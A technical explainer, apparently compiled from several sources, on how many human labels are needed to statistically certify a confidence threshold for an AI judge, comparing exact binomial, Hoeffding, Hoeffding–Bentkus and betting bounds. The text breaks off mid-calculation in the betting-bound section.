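# How many human labels are needed to certify a confidence threshold for an AI judge

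## What does it mean to certify a confidence threshold for an AI judge?

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the outputs of other models, for example by picking the better of two answers to the same question. Developers use AI judges because human readers are slow and expensive. But a judge's verdict is a guess at what a person would have preferred, and some guesses are much better than others. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) proposes letting the judge abstain when its confidence is low, then using human labels to prove that people agree with the remaining verdicts at a rate the user picks in advance. The labels are the expensive part, and calculating how many are needed requires an exact statement of what they prove.

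### The judge, the threshold and the labels

Jung and colleagues give the example of a million pairs of model answers, too many for people to compare. Suppose a developer runs an AI judge on all of them and pays people to label 250 pairs picked at random. These pairs are the calibration set, and n is the number of pairs in it. If several people label the same pair, the majority's choice counts as the human label.

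For every pair, the judge produces a verdict and a confidence score, which is meant to be higher when humans are more likely to agree with the verdict. The score might be the probability the model assigns to its own verdict, or the level of agreement among several simulated annotators, each one the same judge prompted with a different person's past choices. The developer then sets a threshold, λ. If a pair's score is at or above λ, the pair is an accepted item and the developer uses the verdict. Otherwise, the judge abstains, and the pair goes to a person or a stronger model, or is left unjudged.

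Coverage, c, is the share of all items that the judge accepts. If 40% of the pairs score 0.8 or more, a threshold of λ = 0.8 means the judge settles 400,000 of the million pairs, and about 100 of the 250 human labels fall on accepted pairs. The number of these accepted labels, m, is roughly n times c. The other 150 or so labels don't help estimate how often people disagree with the accepted verdicts.

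A confidence score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that 80% of people would agree with the judge. Jung and colleagues found that the probabilities of GPT-4-turbo, the strongest judge they tried, overestimated human agreement when used as confidence scores. So the developer cannot set λ to 0.9 and expect 90% agreement, but has to use human labels to establish how much agreement a given threshold delivers.

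### The guarantee

The quantity of interest is the disagreement rate on accepted items:

R(λ) = P(verdict differs from the human label, given that the score is at least λ).

Papers also call it selective risk or false discovery rate. Nobody knows its value, since finding out would mean labelling all 400,000 accepted pairs. The developer chooses a tolerated disagreement rate α, say 0.1, which makes the agreement target 1 − α equal to 90%. The developer also chooses a failure probability δ, say 0.05, which makes the confidence level 1 − δ equal to 95%. To certify a threshold is to pick λ from the calibration set by a procedure that satisfies

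P(R(λ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability is, as Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, put it, "over the randomness of the calibration data".

Certifying a confidence threshold involves two probabilities. The agreement target is the share of accepted pairs on which people would side with the judge, here at least 90%. The confidence level is the probability, over random draws of the calibration set, that the procedure picks a threshold that meets this target. If a thousand developers each drew their own 250 labels and ran the same procedure at 95% confidence, on average no more than 50 of them would end up with a threshold whose true disagreement rate is above 10%. Statisticians have used this two-level form since the 1940s for tolerance regions. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example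 of a region that contains 90% of future test points with probability 99%. Raising the 99% to 99.9% would make this claim less likely to be false but leave the 90% target unchanged.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound in three ways. It is an average over accepted items, so 90% agreement could mean 97% on easy questions and 70% on hard ones. It also doesn't limit how high the disagreement rate can be for the unlucky 50 developers. Finally, δ limits the share of all developers who get a false certificate, not the share of issued certificates that are false. If all thousand developers brought a judge with a true disagreement rate of 11% at every threshold, up to 50 of them could expect a certificate, and all of those certificates would be false. The other 950 or more would find no threshold that passes, so their judges would abstain on everything, which by convention counts as the guarantee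 holding.

### Why the observed rate is not enough

Suppose the developer fixes λ = 0.8 before looking at any labels, and people disagree with 5 of the 100 accepted verdicts. The observed disagreement rate is 5%, half the rate the developer tolerates. The observed rate alone doesn't certify the threshold, because it varies from one calibration set to the next and can be well below the true rate.

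Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, treats each label as the flip of a biased coin. If the true disagreement rate is R, the probability of seeing k or fewer disagreements among m accepted labels is the lower tail of a binomial distribution:

P(Bin(m, R) ≤ k) = Σ (m choose j) R^j (1 − R)^(m − j), summed over j from 0 to k.

With m = 100, k = 5 and R = 0.1, the tail probability is 0.058. A judge that disagrees with humans exactly 10% of the time, the most the developer tolerates, would produce 5 or fewer disagreements in 5.8% of samples. The threshold therefore passes at δ = 0.1, and the developer may claim 90% agreement, but it fails at δ = 0.05 on the same labels. With 4 disagreements the tail probability would have been 2.4%, which passes at both levels, and with 6 it would have been 11.7%, which fails at both.

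A developer who trusted the observed rate would do much worse. A threshold with a true disagreement rate of 11%, which misses the target, would still show 10 or fewer disagreements in 100 labels about 45% of the time, and the developer would accept it each time.

### P-values and upper limits

The 5.8% is a p-value. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats certification as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the threshold is bad, meaning R(λ) > α, and certifying the threshold means rejecting that hypothesis. A valid p-value is a number computed from the labels that, when the null hypothesis is true, has probability at most u of being u or less, for every value u. So a developer who certifies a fixed threshold only when its p-value is at most δ will certify a bad one with probability at most δ. When each label either agrees or disagrees with the judge,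 the p-value is the binomial tail above with R set to α. Using α is enough because any higher disagreement rate makes such a low count of disagreements even less likely.

An upper confidence limit is based on the same tail probability as the p-value. The p-value is the probability of a count of k or lower when the true rate is α. The upper limit is the largest rate R for which that probability, P(Bin(m, R) ≤ k), is still at least δ. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, or exact binomial bound. Over repeated draws of the calibration set, the true rate is at or below this limit with probability at least 1 − δ.

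Testing with one is the same as testing with the other. The binomial tail shrinks steadily as R grows, and the upper limit is the point where it has shrunk to δ. If that point lies at or below α, then the tail at α must be δ or less, which is to say that the p-value passes. If the point lies above α, the tail at α is still larger than δ and the p-value fails. Bates and colleagues call this the duality between p-values and confidence intervals. For 5 disagreements in 100 accepted labels and an agreement target of 90%, the numbers are:

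| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| p-value | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Upper limit on R(λ) | 9.1% | 10.2% |
| Certified at 90%? | yes | no |

The upper limit is a little more useful when a test fails. At δ = 0.05, the developer can still claim 89.7% agreement, but not 90%.

It matters that the calculation is exact. Many people would instead treat the distribution as a bell curve and add a multiple of the standard error to the observed error rate. For 5 errors in 100 at δ = 0.05, that approximation gives an upper limit of 8.6%, and the developer would certify a threshold that the exact test rejects. Langford warns against it because the binomial distribution looks nothing like a bell curve when the error rate is near zero, and low error rates are what people want to certify.

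### Independent draws from one distribution

Certification assumes that the calibration items and the future items are independent draws from one distribution. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists this assumption first, and Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in this kind of analysis.

If the developer picks the 250 pairs at random from the million, the assumption is true for practical purposes, and the certificate covers that million. It does not cover next month's batch. If the new pairs come from newer models, or from users who ask different questions, R(λ) may have changed, and the developer cannot detect this from the old labels. Jung and colleagues concede that developers often have to calibrate on outputs from known models and then judge unknown ones. Their guarantee held under the one shift of this kind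 that they tried, which is encouraging but proves little about other shifts. Independence can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. Twenty pairs taken from one long conversation probably provide less information than twenty independent pairs, and a binomial calculation that counts them as twenty will be too optimistic.

The assumption also doesn't require the judge to be accurate or its training data to resemble the items it evaluates. As Bates and colleagues point out, only the calibration data and the test data have to match. But the developer must settle the judge, its prompt and its confidence score before using the calibration labels. If the developer rewrites the prompt until the judge does well on those 250 pairs, the same pairs can no longer be used to certify the threshold.

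The value of m is random, since the developer cannot know beforehand how many of the 250 labels will fall on accepted pairs. This does not weaken the guarantee, because for a fixed threshold the bound fails with probability at most δ whatever value m takes, and therefore also on average over those values.

### From image classifiers to judges

That last argument and most of the method come from Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Classifiers that may decline to answer date back to 1950s work on character recognition, where this was called the reject option. Geifman and El-Yaniv took trained neural networks for classifying images, put a threshold on their confidence, and required the probability that the true error rate on accepted images exceeded a chosen target to be less than δ. They used the exact binomial bound and split δ evenly among the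 thresholds they tried. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee with probability 99.9% that the network's top five guesses missed the correct label on at most 2% of accepted images, while still accepting almost 60% of all images.

Jung and colleagues applied this to AI judges, with the judge in place of the classifier and the human preference in place of the correct label. They also changed how the search over thresholds works and tested the result with calibration sets of about 500 human labels. In August 2026 Li and colleagues extended the framework from pairs to as many as 20 candidate answers, and Badshah and colleagues applied it to judges that check facts and search the web when they are unsure.

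Geifman and El-Yaniv had far more labels than the developer does, with about 25,000 labelled images for calibration. With that many, an observed error rate of 1.8% was low enough to certify a target of 2% for one of their networks. The developer with 100 accepted labels has an observed error rate of 5% and cannot certify a target of 10% at δ = 0.05.

### What sets the number of labels

Once the developer has chosen α and δ, the number of labels depends on the margin, the coverage and the number of thresholds tried.

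The margin is the distance between the true disagreement rate and α. With 100 accepted labels, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a threshold passes if there are at most 4 disagreements. A threshold with a true rate of 2% passes 95% of the time, but one with a true rate of 5% passes only 44% of the time, even though 5% is well below α. The guarantee limits only the chance of certifying a bad threshold, so a developer with a thin margin needs more labels to reliably certify a good one.

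Only human labels on cases that clear the confidence threshold count toward certification, so lower coverage requires more labels. Getting about 100 usable labels takes 250 in total at 40% coverage and about 1,000 at 10%.

The developer rarely knows in advance that 0.8 is the right threshold to test. Trying twenty thresholds and keeping whichever looks best raises the risk of a false certificate, because any of them could pass by luck. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds tested. With δ = 0.05 and twenty thresholds, each one needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, so 100 accepted labels could contain at most 2 disagreements, down from 4. Fixed-sequence testing goes through the thresholds in an order set in advance and stops at the first failure, so it doesn't need to divide δ.

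## How many accepted labels does the exact binomial bound require at a single threshold?

If a threshold is fixed in advance, whether it passes depends only on the number of accepted labels, m, and the number of disagreements among them, k. To certify 90% agreement at 90% confidence, 22 accepted labels are enough if people agree with the judge on all of them. But if the judge's true disagreement rate is 5%, that happens only about a third of the time. An 80% chance of passing requires 128 accepted labels at that rate, and 3,905 if the true rate is 9%.

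### Why the number of disagreements is binomial

A binomial count needs independent trials that all have the same probability. Accepted pairs vary in difficulty, but the developer draws every pair at random, so each accepted pair is equally likely to be a hard one. Before anyone looks at it, its probability of a disagreement is therefore R(λ), the average over all accepted pairs.

Badshah and colleagues prove the rest in two steps. First, whether the judge accepts a pair depends only on that pair's score and λ, so the accepted pairs are independent of each other. Second, the accepted pairs all come from the distribution of pairs scoring at least λ. Given m accepted labels, k therefore follows Bin(m, R(λ)). Jung and colleagues use the same fact to compute their limits.

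The argument fails if the threshold λ depends on the labels. A developer who sets λ just above the highest-scoring disagreement will always see k = 0, however bad the judge is.

It also fails if the developer counts correlated answers as independent observations. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) certified confidence thresholds for AI models that answer questions about medical images, with a tolerated error rate of 20%. Five models answered every question, and models tend to get the same questions wrong. When the researchers treated the five answers to each question as independent observations, they certified a threshold that accepted 26.9% of the answers on one benchmark. Its error rate on the test questions was 20.9%, above the tolerated rate. When they treated each question as a single observation, the same statistical bound certified a threshold that accepted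 only 6.0% of the answers.

The same problem arises when an AI judge compares several pairs of answers to one prompt. The simplest remedy is to label one randomly chosen pair per prompt, so that m counts prompts.

### From the binomial tail to the upper limit

Written as an equation, the exact binomial bound, U, is the solution of

Σ (m choose j) U^j (1 − U)^(m − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k.

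To see why U is a valid limit, suppose it is below the true rate R. The sum on the left shrinks as the rate rises, so at R it is less than δ. A judge with rate R would therefore produce a count as low as the observed one, or lower, with probability less than δ. So the limit falls below the true rate with probability at most δ, whatever the true rate is.

The equation has no simple solution for most values of k, but there is a way to turn it into a standard function. Imagine m random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, one for each accepted label, and call a label a disagreement if its number is below R. The count of disagreements is then Bin(m, R). At most k of the numbers are below R exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest number is at least R. The (k + 1)th smallest of m such numbers has a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k, so

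P(Bin(m, R) ≤ k) = P(Beta(k + 1, m − k) ≥ R).

Setting this to δ gives the limit as a quantile of the beta distribution:

U = BetaInv(1 − δ; k + 1, m − k).

If people disagree with all m verdicts, the limit is 1. For the developer who saw 5 disagreements in 100 accepted labels, the limit is BetaInv(0.95; 6, 95) = 10.2%, which a spreadsheet can compute in one cell.

Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, derives an approximation that is less accurate but easier to interpret. If r = k/m is the observed rate, and z_δ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ (1.28 for δ = 0.1 and 1.64 for δ = 0.05), then

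U ≈ r + z_δ √(r(1 − r)/m) + [(1 − 2r) z_δ² + 2 − r] / (3m).

For 5 disagreements in 100 at δ = 0.05, the three terms are 5.0%, 3.6% and 1.5%, which add up to 10.0%. The first two add up to the bell-curve limit of 8.6%. The third corrects for the lopsided shape of the binomial distribution and for the fact that k is a whole number. It shrinks in proportion to 1/m, while the second shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m, so the bell-curve limit has a much smaller error in large samples.

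The exact bound uses the fact that each label either agrees or disagrees with the judge. Hoeffding-type bounds also work for graded losses, but they need more labels.

### The fewest labels that can pass

With no disagreements, the sum has only one term and the equation becomes (1 − U)^m = δ. The upper limit is U = 1 − δ^(1/m), and it is at or below α when (1 − α)^m ≤ δ. Taking logarithms, and remembering that both are negative, gives

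m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.1 the ratio is 21.9, so the developer needs 22 accepted labels. At 95% confidence, a 90% agreement target requires 29 labels, a 95% target requires 59, and a 99% target requires 299.

When α is small, −ln(1 − α) is close to α, so the minimum is roughly ln(1/δ)/α. At 95% confidence this is about 3/α, known as the rule of three. Halving the tolerated disagreement rate doubles the minimum. Raising the confidence level requires far fewer extra labels. With α = 0.1, each tenfold cut in δ adds only about 22.

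A better bound can't lower this minimum. With 21 accepted labels, a judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% would show no disagreements 10.9% of the time. Any rule that certifies a judge after 21 agreements out of 21 would therefore have a more than 10% chance of certifying a judge whose true disagreement rate is slightly above 10%.

A developer shouldn't plan on a sample with no disagreements, though. The judge has an 80% chance of 22 agreements in a row only if its true disagreement rate is about 1% or lower, a tenth of what the developer tolerates. For the same chance at the 99% target, where the minimum is 299 labels, the true rate must be below 0.1%.

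### How many disagreements the sample can contain

If people disagree with some verdicts, the threshold can still pass, but m must be larger. The table gives the smallest number of accepted labels for which the upper limit is at or below α.

| Disagreements seen | 90% agreement, 90% confidence | 90% agreement, 95% confidence | 95% agreement, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 29 | 59 |
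| 1 | 38 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 52 | 61 | 124 |
| 3 | 65 | 76 | 153 |
| 4 | 78 | 89 | 181 |
| 5 | 91 | 103 | 208 |

The developer with 5 disagreements in 100 was three labels short of a certificate at 95% confidence.

The first disagreement adds the most to the number of labels required. In the 90%/90% column it adds 16, the fifth adds 13, and the number added by each further disagreement slowly approaches 1/α, or 10. The highest observed disagreement rate that passes therefore rises toward 10% as the sample size m grows. It is 2.6% (1 in 38) with one disagreement and 5.5% (5 in 91) with five.

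The developer has to choose the size of the labelled set before seeing the results, or use a method designed for repeated checks. Reading down the column as labels come in isn't valid, because it gives the judge more than one chance to pass. Suppose the developer labels 22 accepted pairs, finds one disagreement, labels another 16, finds no more, and declares that 1 in 38 passes. A judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% passes the first check 9.8% of the time, and fails it but passes the second another 4.5% of the time. The total is 14.3%, when the developer promised at most 10%. Continuing to 52 labels and allowing two disagreements would raise it to 17.3%.

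### Planning for a judge that is good but not perfect

The table tells the developer whether a finished sample passes, but not how large a sample to collect. That depends on power, which here means the probability that a judge whose true disagreement rate R is below α passes the test. To calculate it, first find the largest number of disagreements the test allows, k*, which is the largest k with P(Bin(m, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ. The power is then

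P(Bin(m, R) ≤ k*).

The required sample is the smallest m for which this reaches the chosen level, usually 80% or 90%. Finding it exactly means trying one value of m after another. Krishnamoorthy and Peng's *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion* gives a normal approximation that works well as a first estimate.

To derive it, treat the number of disagreements as a bell curve. At the highest tolerated rate, α, the count has mean mα and standard deviation √(mα(1 − α)). For a judge at that rate to pass with probability only δ, the cutoff has to be about

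mα − z_δ √(mα(1 − α)).

The good judge's count has mean mR and standard deviation √(mR(1 − R)). Let β be the chance that the good judge fails, so that 80% power means β = 0.2 and z_β = 0.84. With probability 1 − β, the good judge's count is below

mR + z_β √(mR(1 − R)).

The sample is just large enough when these two numbers are equal. Solving for m gives

m ≈ [z_δ √(α(1 − α)) + z_β √(R(1 − R))]² / (α − R)².

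With α = δ = 0.1 and a true rate of 5%, the numerator is (1.28 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.218)², or about 0.3225. Dividing by 0.05² gives 129. The exact calculation gives almost the same answers across a wide range of true rates:

| True disagreement rate | Formula | Exact minimum m | Disagreements allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39 | 38 | 1 |
| 5% | 129 | 128 | 8 |
| 8% | 939 | 932 | 81 |
| 9% | 3,910 | 3,905 | 366 |

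All of these counts are for 90% agreement, 90% confidence and 80% power. They include only accepted labels, so the total number of labels is about 1/c times as large.

The margin, α − R, matters most because the formula divides by its square. Random variation in the observed rate shrinks with the square root of m, so halving the margin requires about four times as many labels. Going from a margin of 2 points to 1 point raises the requirement from 932 to 3,905. Going from 5 points to 1 multiplies it by about 30, rather than the 25 the square alone would give, because the observed rate varies more when the true rate is 9% than when it is 5%. If the true rate is exactly α, the judge passes with probability at most δ, no matter how many labels are used.

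The confidence level affects the requirement much less than the margin does. *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs* (A'Hern, 2001) uses the exact binomial distribution to solve the same problem for clinical trials that test whether a treatment's success rate is above some minimum. Telling a success rate of 95% from one of 90%, at δ = 0.05 and with 80% power, takes 179 patients, at least 168 of whom must respond. For an AI judge, this means 179 accepted labels with at most 11 disagreements. If the judge's true disagreement rate is 5%, cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the requirement from 128 labels to 287, a little more than double. Cutting the margin from 5 points to 2 raises it more than sevenfold.

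When Badshah and colleagues tightened δ from 0.05 to 0.01 for a small AI judge on a set of trivia questions, coverage fell from 63% to 53% at a 90% agreement target and from 91% to 87% at an 85% target. At an 80% target, coverage was 100% for both values of δ.

Raising the power from 80% to 90% at δ = 0.05 increases the requirement from 179 to 239 accepted labels, according to A'Hern's tables. The extra labels are probably worthwhile when labelling a second calibration set would be slow, because with 80% power one good judge in five fails the test.

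To plan how many labels to collect, the developer has to guess R, which the labels are meant to measure. If the developer collects 128 accepted labels because they expect R to be 5%, the judge passes 81% of the time if R is 5%, 93% if it is 4%, and 64% if it is 6%. A bad guess can't produce a false certificate more often than δ allows, because the test doesn't use the guess. The only risk is that the developer pays for the labels and gets no certificate.

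For small samples, the formula is better as a starting point than as the final answer. A'Hern gives the example of a trial designed to distinguish a 20% response rate from 5%, at δ = 0.05 and with 90% power. The normal approximation gives 34 patients, but with that sample size the best available cutoff has only 84% power. The exact design needs 38. The formula can also overestimate the sample size. For the judge that needs 179 labels, Krishnamoorthy and Peng's approximation gives 183.

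### Why more labels can lower the chance of passing

Power moves in a sawtooth as m increases, rather than rising steadily. At α = δ = 0.1, a judge can pass with up to 8 disagreements whether the sample has 128 accepted labels or 139, so the extra 11 labels add chances to disagree without raising the limit. For a judge with a true disagreement rate of 5%, the chance of passing falls from 80.8% at 128 labels to 73.9% at 139. At 140 labels, the limit rises to 9 disagreements and the chance of passing jumps to 83.6%.

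This happens because k must be a whole number. The developer wants a judge with a true rate of 10% to pass exactly 10% of the time, but usually no cutoff achieves that, so the exact test uses the one that comes closest without exceeding 10%. Such a judge passes 9.7% of the time at 128 labels but only 5.6% of the time at 139. The test at 139 labels is therefore nearly twice as strict as the developer intended, and good judges are also more likely to fail it.

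The statistical software company SAS shows the same pattern in its documentation with an example about late flights. The power is 80.4% with 119 flights, 76.2% with 122 and 81.2% with 123, and it doesn't stay above 80% until 130. According to the documentation, the peaks fall at the same sample sizes whatever the true rate is, because they depend only on the cutoff. A developer can therefore choose a sample size at a peak without knowing R.

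The developer can't set the number of accepted labels, m, exactly. Planning for 128 is risky because even 130 would lower the power to 79.6%. For a judge with a true rate of 5%, the power stays above 80% from 152 accepted labels onwards, so 152 is the safer number to plan for.

A developer who ends up with 139 accepted labels can raise the chance of passing from 73.9% to 80.8% by discarding 11 of them at random. This is valid as long as the developer decides to do so before seeing any labels.

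### Shorter intervals and what they give up

Many statisticians consider the exact bound too conservative, because its actual failure probability is often well below δ. The two best-known alternatives give tighter upper limits from the same labels.

The mid-p method changes the p-value. It counts only half the probability of the observed number of disagreements:

mid-p = P(Bin(m, α) < k) + ½ P(Bin(m, α) = k).

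For 5 disagreements in 100 with α = 0.1, the p-value drops from 5.8% to 4.1%, so the developer can certify the threshold at 95% confidence, which was not possible with the exact test. For a judge with a true disagreement rate of 5%, at α = δ = 0.1 and with 80% power, the method requires 110 accepted labels instead of 128. But the cutoff at 110 labels is 7 disagreements, and a judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% would pass 13.0% of the time, more than the 10% permitted by δ.

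The problem is worst in small samples. With no disagreements, mid-p would certify 90% agreement at 90% confidence after 16 labels. But a judge that disagrees with people 10% of the time has an 18.5% chance of showing no disagreements in 16 labels, almost twice the 10% failure rate that 90% confidence allows.

Bayesian intervals start from a prior distribution over R and update it with the labels. The usual choice is the Jeffreys prior, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, and the upper limit is then

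BetaInv(1 − δ; k + ½, m − k + ½).

The Jeffreys limit and the exact bound are both quantiles of beta distributions, and their parameters differ only by a half. Thulin shows that in large samples the exact limit is on average about 1/(2m) further from the true rate than the Jeffreys limit is, which is half a percentage point at m = 100. For 5 disagreements in 100, the Jeffreys limit at δ = 0.05 is 9.6%, so it also certifies the threshold.

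By using a Jeffreys interval, the developer gives up a guarantee that holds for every possible true rate. Jeffreys intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time averaged over many true rates, but they can contain it noticeably less often for particular rates. Thulin finds that with 250 observations, a two-sided 95% Jeffreys interval contains the true rate only about 88% of the time in the worst case across true rates from 1% to 99%. Even with 2,000 observations, the worst case is below 94%. Thulin also notes that the bad cases usually occur near 0 and 1. This matters here because people want judges with low disagreement rates.

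A certificate is supposed to hold whatever the true disagreement rate is, so the argument for the shorter intervals is less convincing here. Those who prefer them say average performance is the more sensible standard, since the worst case may occur at a rate nobody cares about. That is reasonable for estimating a disagreement rate as accurately as possible.

One could also make the Jeffreys interval stricter until its worst-case coverage meets the promised level, but then it loses its advantage. In one of Thulin's examples, a two-sided interval for a true rate of 50%, the stricter version needs about 186 more observations than the exact interval to reach the same width.

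## How many more labels do the Hoeffding and Hoeffding–Bentkus bounds require?

Many papers certify thresholds with Hoeffding's inequality or one of its refinements instead of the exact binomial bound. These inequalities work for any loss (a measure of how bad a verdict is) between 0 and 1, while the exact bound only works when each label either agrees or disagrees with the verdict. Because the inequalities are more general, they require more labels. Suppose people disagree with exactly 5% of the accepted verdicts and the developer wants to certify 90% agreement at 95% confidence. The exact bound requires 120 labels on accepted verdicts, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound requires 160, and the simplest form of Hoeffding's inequality requires 600.

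### Two forms of Hoeffding's inequality

Let r be the observed disagreement rate among m accepted labels. If the true rate is α or higher, the probability of observing a rate of r or lower, for r below α, is at most

exp(−2m(α − r)²).

This is a valid p-value, so the threshold passes if it is at most δ. Solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(α − r)²).

For α = 0.1, r = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding bound requires 2.996/0.005 = 599.1 labels, so the developer needs 600, assuming 30 of them are disagreements. Bates and colleagues include this form of the bound only as an illustration and recommend tighter bounds in practice.

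The simple Hoeffding bound requires more labels than necessary because it uses only the gap between r and α. It allows for a variance of 0.25 per label, the same as a fair coin flip, but labels with a 10% disagreement rate have a variance of only 0.09. The excess grows as the target gets stricter. With no disagreements, simple Hoeffding needs ln(1/δ)/(2α²) labels, while the exact bound needs only about ln(1/δ)/α. At 95% confidence, a 90% agreement target requires 150 labels with simple Hoeffding and 29 with the exact bound, while a 99% target requires 14,979 and 299.

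Hoeffding also proved a tighter version, in which the p-value is

exp(−m h(r, α)), where h(r, α) = r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α)).

Here h is the relative entropy, which measures how different a coin that lands heads with probability r is from one that lands heads with probability α. It is always at least 2(α − r)², so this version never needs more labels than the simple one. For r = 0.05 and α = 0.1, h is 0.01671, and 2.996/0.01671 = 179.3. The requirement therefore falls from 600 labels to 180, of which 9 are disagreements. With no disagreements, the p-value equals the exact p-value, (1 − α)^m, so 29 labels are enough.

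### The Bentkus and Hoeffding–Bentkus p-values

The Bentkus inequality gives a p-value that looks almost like the exact one:

e × P(Bin(m, α) ≤ ⌈mr⌉),

where e is 2.718 and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For agree-or-disagree labels, passing this test at δ is the same as passing the exact test at δ/e. A developer who uses it at 95% confidence is really running the exact test at 98.2% confidence. With 8 disagreements in 160 labels, the binomial tail is 1.74%, and multiplying by e gives 4.7%, which passes. With 7 in 140, the result is 7.0%, which fails.

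The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is the smaller of the relative-entropy and Bentkus p-values. Taking the smaller of two p-values normally breaks the guarantee, because a bad threshold can then pass by passing either test. It is safe here because both p-values depend only on r and neither falls as r rises, as Kotte (2026) points out in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*. Each test therefore passes whenever r is below some cutoff, and the combined test is the same as the test with the higher cutoff, which is valid on its own.

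The table gives the number of accepted labels each bound needs to certify 90% agreement at 95% confidence. The first four columns of numbers apply to samples that are already labeled. The last column is for planning and gives the smallest sample with at least an 80% chance of passing if the true disagreement rate is 5%.

| Bound | No disagreements | 1 disagreement | 5 disagreements | Exactly 5% observed | 80% power, true rate 5% |
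|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | 150 | 170 | 240 | 600 | 783 |
| Relative-entropy Hoeffding | 29 | 56 | 123 | 180 | 286 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 29 | 56 | 118 | 160 | 249 |
| Exact binomial | 29 | 46 | 103 | 120 | 179 |

For planning, Hoeffding–Bentkus needs 39% more labels than the exact bound, and simple Hoeffding needs more than four times as many.

The gap is wider for judges that only just meet the target. When r is close to α, the number of labels needed grows with the square of how many standard errors the test requires between r and α. At δ = 0.05, the exact test requires 1.64 standard errors, Bentkus 2.09 and relative-entropy Hoeffding 2.45. Hoeffding–Bentkus therefore needs about 1.6 times as many labels as the exact test, and relative-entropy Hoeffding about 2.2 times as many. Simple Hoeffding needs about 6.2 times as many at α = 0.1.

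### Why Hoeffding–Bentkus never beats the exact bound on agree-or-disagree labels

The proof takes a few lines. Let X follow Bin(m, α) and let k = mr be the observed number of disagreements, so that the exact p-value is P(X ≤ k). For any s > 0, the quantity e^(s(k − X)) is at least 1 when X ≤ k and is positive otherwise. Its average is therefore at least P(X ≤ k):

P(X ≤ k) ≤ e^(sk) (1 − α + αe^(−s))^m.

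This is the Chernoff inequality. When r is below α, choosing the s that minimizes the right-hand side turns it into exp(−m h(r, α)), so the exact p-value is no larger than the relative-entropy one. When r is α or more, Angelopoulos and colleagues set the relative-entropy p-value to 1, which the exact p-value cannot exceed.

Since k is a whole number, rounding does not change it, and the Bentkus p-value is e times the exact p-value. The exact p-value is therefore no larger than either the Hoeffding or the Bentkus p-value, so every threshold that Hoeffding–Bentkus certifies also passes the exact test.

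Bates and colleagues say that the exact bound should always be used when the loss is 0 or 1. The main argument against it is speed, and *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) suggests Hoeffding's inequality for large jobs because the exact bound takes longer to compute at many thresholds. But the exact bound needs only one beta quantile per threshold, and a computer can calculate thousands of those in about a second, at far less cost than human labels.

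### When labels are graded

The exact bound applies only when each loss is either 0 or 1. The loss can fall between 0 and 1 if a developer asks five people about each pair and uses the fraction who disagree with the judge, or has the judge give scores and measures how far each one is from a human score. *C-SafeGen (2026)* similarly uses the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound to certify a limit on the risk of text generated by a language model. If the choice made by most of the five people counts as the human label, the loss is still 0 or 1, and the exact bound applies.

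Hoeffding's and Bentkus's inequalities cover graded losses because yes-or-no losses are close to the worst case. Replacing each graded loss L with a coin flip that equals 1 with probability L and 0 otherwise keeps the mean the same but makes the total more variable. The average of any convex (upward-curving) function of the total therefore cannot fall. Hoeffding's proof uses an exponential function and Bentkus's uses a ramp, both of which are convex.

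The same argument fails for the exact binomial tail because the tail corresponds to a step function, which is not convex. For example, two losses that are each 0 or 0.5 always add up to 1 or less, but two yes-or-no losses sometimes add up to 2. The factor e accounts for this difference.

Hoeffding–Bentkus uses only the average loss, which is a weakness when losses are graded. Suppose five people label each of 100 accepted pairs. On 75 pairs all five agree with the judge, and on each of the other 25 one person disagrees, which gives a loss of 0.2. The average loss is 5%, and the developer wants to certify that the true average is at most 10%, with δ = 0.05. The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is 15.7%, the same as for 5 outright disagreements in 100. But the graded losses vary much less, with a variance of 0.0075 instead of 0.0475, so their average is a more precise estimate.

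### Bounds that use the variance

The empirical Bernstein bound estimates the variance from the sample. If s is the sample standard deviation, the upper limit is

r + s √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)).

In the example, the three terms are 5.0%, 2.4% and 8.7%, which add up to 16.1%. The second term is small because the variance is low, but the third doesn't depend on the variance, and in a sample of 100 it accounts for most of the 10% allowance. With the same mix of losses, the developer would need 248 pairs to pass, compared with 160 for Hoeffding–Bentkus.

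Betting-based bounds avoid that fixed cost. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) developed them in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the average loss is below α. After each label, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 − ν(L − α),

where the stake ν is between 0 and 1 and the gambler must choose it before seeing the label. If the true average loss is α or more, no bet is favourable, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. Ville's inequality then says that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. At δ = 0.05, the developer can certify the threshold if the wealth reaches 20.

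Take the simplest strategy, which keeps ν at 1. With α = 0.1, each unanimous pair multiplies the wealth by 1.1, and each pair with one dissenter multiplies it by 0.9. After all 100 pairs the wealth is

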